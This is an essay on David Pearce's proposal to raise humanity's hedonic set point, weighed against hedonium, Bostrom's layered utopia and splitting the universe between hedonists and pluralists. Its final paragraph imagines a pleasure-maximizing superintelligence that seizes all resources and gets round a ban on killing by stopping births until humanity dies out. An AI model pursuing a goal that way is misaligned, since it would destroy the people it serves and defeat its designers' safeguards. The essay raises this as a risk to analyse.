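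In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) worked out how the missing stretch has this effect. When they removed it from human kidney cells, the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. FAAH-OUT normally stops the cell from switching FAAH off, and it also contains a short sequence that boosts FAAH's activity. This explains her high anandamide fairly well. It doesn't prove that the anandamide explains her cheerfulness, because an experiment on kidney cells can't measure mood and she is only one person.

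Cameron's condition also has drawbacks. She has often noticed a burn only when she smelt her own flesh, and the joints in her hip and thumb had badly degenerated before she felt anything. She also forgets words in the middle of sentences. Children born unable to feel any pain usually fare much worse. They may chew their tongues and fingers or walk on broken bones, and some die young of injuries that other children would have avoided. One cause of this inability is damage to the gene SCN9A, which is first on HedWeb's list of a dozen or so genes that Pearce thinks people could modify to make unpleasant experiences feel less bad. He acknowledges that each of these genes may have several functions and that many genes affect each trait.

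Drug trials have been discouraging. Mikaeili and colleagues report that companies spent twenty years developing drugs that block FAAH, and none had reached the clinic by 2023. One caused a fatal brain illness, apparently by acting on something other than FAAH. Pearce also had hopes for drugs that block kappa-opioid receptors, but in a large trial of one, navacaprant, depressed patients improved about as much on a placebo as on the drug. HedWeb calls the results of such trials disappointing. All of these trials aimed to relieve pain or illness, a much smaller ambition than making healthy people happier than anyone has ever been. In June 2026 *Nature* reported the first precise editing of single DNA letters in human embryos, but the technique is far from ready for patients.

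### Why the plan appeals to both sides

Gradients of bliss would give a hedonist an enormous increase in pleasure and an end to pain, while letting a pluralist keep most of what hedonium would take away. Pearce (2009), in *A World Without Suffering?*, called raising the set point a "radically conservative" way to improve life, because people could keep most of their existing preferences. Ruth could go on loving Tom and hating opera, for example. Pearce considers uniform bliss the revolutionary option.

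Pearce also expects richer music, stronger love and more interesting work, rather than a contented stupor. Under his plan, boredom could become physically impossible, and people would find some things very interesting and others enthralling. He thinks happier people would feel freer, since depression leaves many unable to act.

The plan permits friendship but does little to protect it. Pearce predicts on HedWeb that talking to AI will be better for people's mental health than talking to other people, even though he is confident that computers feel nothing. A pluralist who wants Ruth to have a friend who likes her back could see her raise her set point, keep all her preferences, and still gradually stop seeing Tom because she found an AI's replies kinder.

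### The hedonist's complaint

Suppose a society living on gradients of bliss has an average mood of +80 and a maximum of +90. Removing the dips would raise the average by an eighth. Memory, language and perception also take up resources. If they use nine-tenths of what each mind requires, removing them would allow the same resources to support ten times as many minds. Hedonium, which has neither the dips nor these abilities, would therefore contain about eleven times as much pleasure as the society. Nearly all of the increase would come from removing the abilities.

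A hedonist who wants the greatest total of pleasure must therefore prefer hedonium, and Pearce concedes this. In the essay that Qualia Computing excerpts, he says classical utilitarians seem committed to it even if it is thousands of years away, because they can't give pleasure less weight for being in the future. He tells them to work for gradients of bliss for now, since nobody could build hedonium yet and hardly anybody wants it.

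Pearce is a negative utilitarian. On that view, people will have fulfilled their duties once suffering is gone, and the bliss is a bonus. He can therefore accept the compromise much more easily than Bentham could. The view also creates a difficulty, because extinction would end suffering too. Pearce says he stresses the bliss partly to make clear that he has "paradise" in mind "rather than oblivion".

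### Does grief survive at +70?

When Tom dies, Ruth knows that he is gone, misses him on Thursdays and would give up a great deal to have him back. But on the new scale, she also feels better at his funeral than anyone feels at a wedding today. Many pluralists think that some feelings fit their objects, and that intense joy does not fit the death of a friend, even if it is less intense than her joy the week before.

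Pearce could point out that people already mourn from different baseline moods. One widow is naturally cheerful and another naturally gloomy, and nobody concludes that the cheerful one loved her husband less. On this reply, her grief is measured by how far her mood falls and what she wishes were different. I think this is right about love, which shows in what people want and do as much as in how they feel. But even the cheerful widow usually has some terrible days, and Pearce's plan would abolish those for everybody. A pluralist who thinks loss ought to hurt would have to give that up. Many people may share this pluralist's reluctance, since about half of those whom Hindriks and Douven offered a pill for almost entirely pleasant experiences refused it.

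Effort is easier to preserve. Ruth's dictionary of a dying language would still take ten years, and she could still fail to finish it. She would never be miserable about it, but the value of an achievement seems to depend more on its difficulty than on how unpleasant it was. She might even be more willing to start, since the work could at worst make her slightly less ecstatic.

Pearce's proposal threatens knowledge more than his talk of preserving preferences suggests. He regards understanding suffering as a necessary evil that helps people get rid of suffering, and thinks they should afterwards aim for "blissful ignorance". His posthumans may have no conception of an experience below zero, or may know of it only as people now know of the Dark Ages. They could read a letter from Tom's brother, who died without forgiving him, and have no idea what was wrong. A pluralist who values understanding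 the past would have to give up understanding most of human history.

### Do the dips have to stay?

Pearce has three main reasons for thinking that gradients would work better than uniform bliss.

His first point concerns motivation. Pearce argued in 1995 that raising dopamine makes people keener to act and interested in more things, so happy people need not be idle. When a reader objected that lifelong happiness would end progress, Pearce answered that depressed people are the ones who get "stuck in a rut". But dopamine increases wanting rather than liking, so engineers would have to raise liking by some other means and make sure wanting kept pace.

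Gradients of bliss would also have to make a small loss of pleasure as urgent as pain. Paul Brand built warning gloves for leprosy patients, who ignored the signal until it hurt. Cameron's burns also give reason for doubt. Neither case is a fair test, because Brand's first signals weren't a drop in pleasure and Cameron's nerves may send no useful signal at all. Still, nobody has shown that a drop to +70 would make a person at +90 snatch her hand from a stove. Pearce suggests backing up the gradients with "smart" implants, which might have to move her hand for her.

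Pearce's second reason for keeping dips is intelligence. To learn, a mind has to register that some things are going better than others, but a rat that presses a lever for pleasure gets the same reward whatever is happening around it. Pearce therefore thinks constant stimulation would destroy critical thinking. But this shows only that whoever does the thinking needs feedback, so the argument for keeping dips weakens as AI does more of the thinking. Pearce allowed in 2009 that people might hand everything mundane to machines and enjoy bliss without dips, and he repeated this in 2026, calling it a more radical option than his own.

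The third is stability. Someone in permanent ecstasy about nothing in particular would have no reason to look after herself or raise children, so over many generations people who still responded to events would outnumber people like her. Pearce thinks this would let a civilization based on gradients last indefinitely. However, the argument shows only that people who respond to events would survive in competition with people in permanent ecstasy. An optimizer could keep the ecstatic people alive and make more of them.

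Pearce seems unsure whether he wants gradients to last. He writes on HedWeb that they may be "only a transitional era", in which each period is more sublime than the last and the gradients come arbitrarily close to pure hedonium. In 2026 he asked a dozen chatbots to outline a programme for growing clusters of human nerve cells in a laboratory that would feel perpetual ecstasy. A pluralist who agrees to raise the set point now might reasonably ask who will decide when to stop raising it.

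### Bostrom's layers

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) tries to show how much could be good about life after machines have made all human work unnecessary. He begins with pleasure, then adds four more layers that a person can accept or reject. The second is the texture of experience, such as an appreciation of beauty or truth that accompanies the pleasure. The third is activity that people do for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, as when players adopt the goal of a game and agree not to take shortcuts. The last is entanglement with other people and their traditions, which can give someone a task that no machine could do in her place.

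Ruth's dictionary shows how the outer layers work. If an AI could compile it in an afternoon, she could still choose to do it by hand, as a climber refuses the cable car. That would give her a purpose, though perhaps a slightly hollow one. It would be less hollow if the six remaining speakers wanted a person to learn their language and sit with them while they talked, because the AI couldn't satisfy that wish, however good its dictionary was.

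Bostrom's utopia is attractive as a place to live both to hedonists, who can stop at the first layer, and to pluralists, who can take all five. It also fills in much of what Pearce leaves to individual preference. But a strict hedonist would still ask how much more pleasure the resources used for climbing mountains and visiting old speakers could have produced.

### Putting the hedonium somewhere else

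Pearce answers the strict hedonist by proposing to divide the universe. People would live on gradients of bliss on one or a few islands, and everything else within reach would become hedonium. He expects most objectors not to mind what happens to lifeless matter far away, and says they would probably shrug at a proposal to convert a rock on the far side of the moon.

For a hedonist, this is far better than having gradients everywhere. Using the earlier figures, if a universe full of hedonium scores 100, gradients of bliss everywhere would score about 9 and an even split about 54. If the islands took up only a billionth of the available matter, the hedonist would lose almost nothing.

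Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss hybrid goods in the Forethought essay that proposed giving the Milky Way to one side and the other galaxies to the other. If hedonists care about bliss and other people care about wisdom, both might agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise. Life on gradients of bliss is a good of this kind. They doubt that hybrids will help much when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. The figures above suggest the same, since making blissful beings wise as well takes resources that could be used to produce more bliss.

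Like the Milky Way deal, Pearce's division suits only pluralists who are content with a small share and don't mind what happens elsewhere. People's indifference about the moon rock may not be good evidence that many of them are like this, because giving up a single rock is a very small loss and their descendants could still live elsewhere.

### Threats and unequal power

A peaceful division requires both sides to keep the agreement for a very long time. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break and find deals that people would never think of. They are more worried about threats. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. Whether or not he gives in, Bob probably ends up with a world he considers worse than one without Alice.

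Hedonists are especially easy to threaten in this way, because they care about pain wherever it occurs. Suppose someone who controls 1 percent of the universe threatens to fill it with minds in agony. If pain is as easy to produce as pleasure, a hedonist should be willing to give up to 1 percent of the universe to prevent this, or up to 10 percent if pain is ten times as easy to produce. Giving in would also encourage others to make similar threats. Pluralists can be threatened in the same way, since they also think pain is bad, but they can also be threatened with other losses, such as the destruction of a culture or a library.

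People living on gradients of bliss might be poor at dealing with any of this. Pearce argues that constitutionally happy people couldn't imagine using a weapon that could kill everyone. If so, they might also fail to imagine someone else using one. When a reader suggested that drugs that increase trust would leave people open to being cheated, Pearce agreed that this was a real problem, though he hoped it would matter less once pleasure was no longer scarce.

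A deal also depends on what each side could do without one. If decisions were made by vote and most voters were pluralists, they might ban hedonium even in galaxies they had no use for. If a few people controlled everything, perhaps none of them would want what Ruth wants. The timing of a deal matters too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people are easier to satisfy before they become very rich, because the wants they still have after that may have no limit. For example, a pluralist who would settle for one galaxy today might later ask for a thousand.

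The most one-sided case is an optimizer that maximizes only pleasure and already controls all the resources. Leaving the Milky Way alone would reduce its resources by about one part in 20 billion, but it has no reason to give up even that, because Ruth and Tom have nothing to offer in return. Pearce expects that a superintelligence with utilitarian aims would wipe people out, and asks whether its designers couldn't add a rule against killing. They would need to word the rule carefully, because an optimizer forbidden to kill anyone could still prevent any more births, wait for the last of the islanders to die of old age, and then convert the island.
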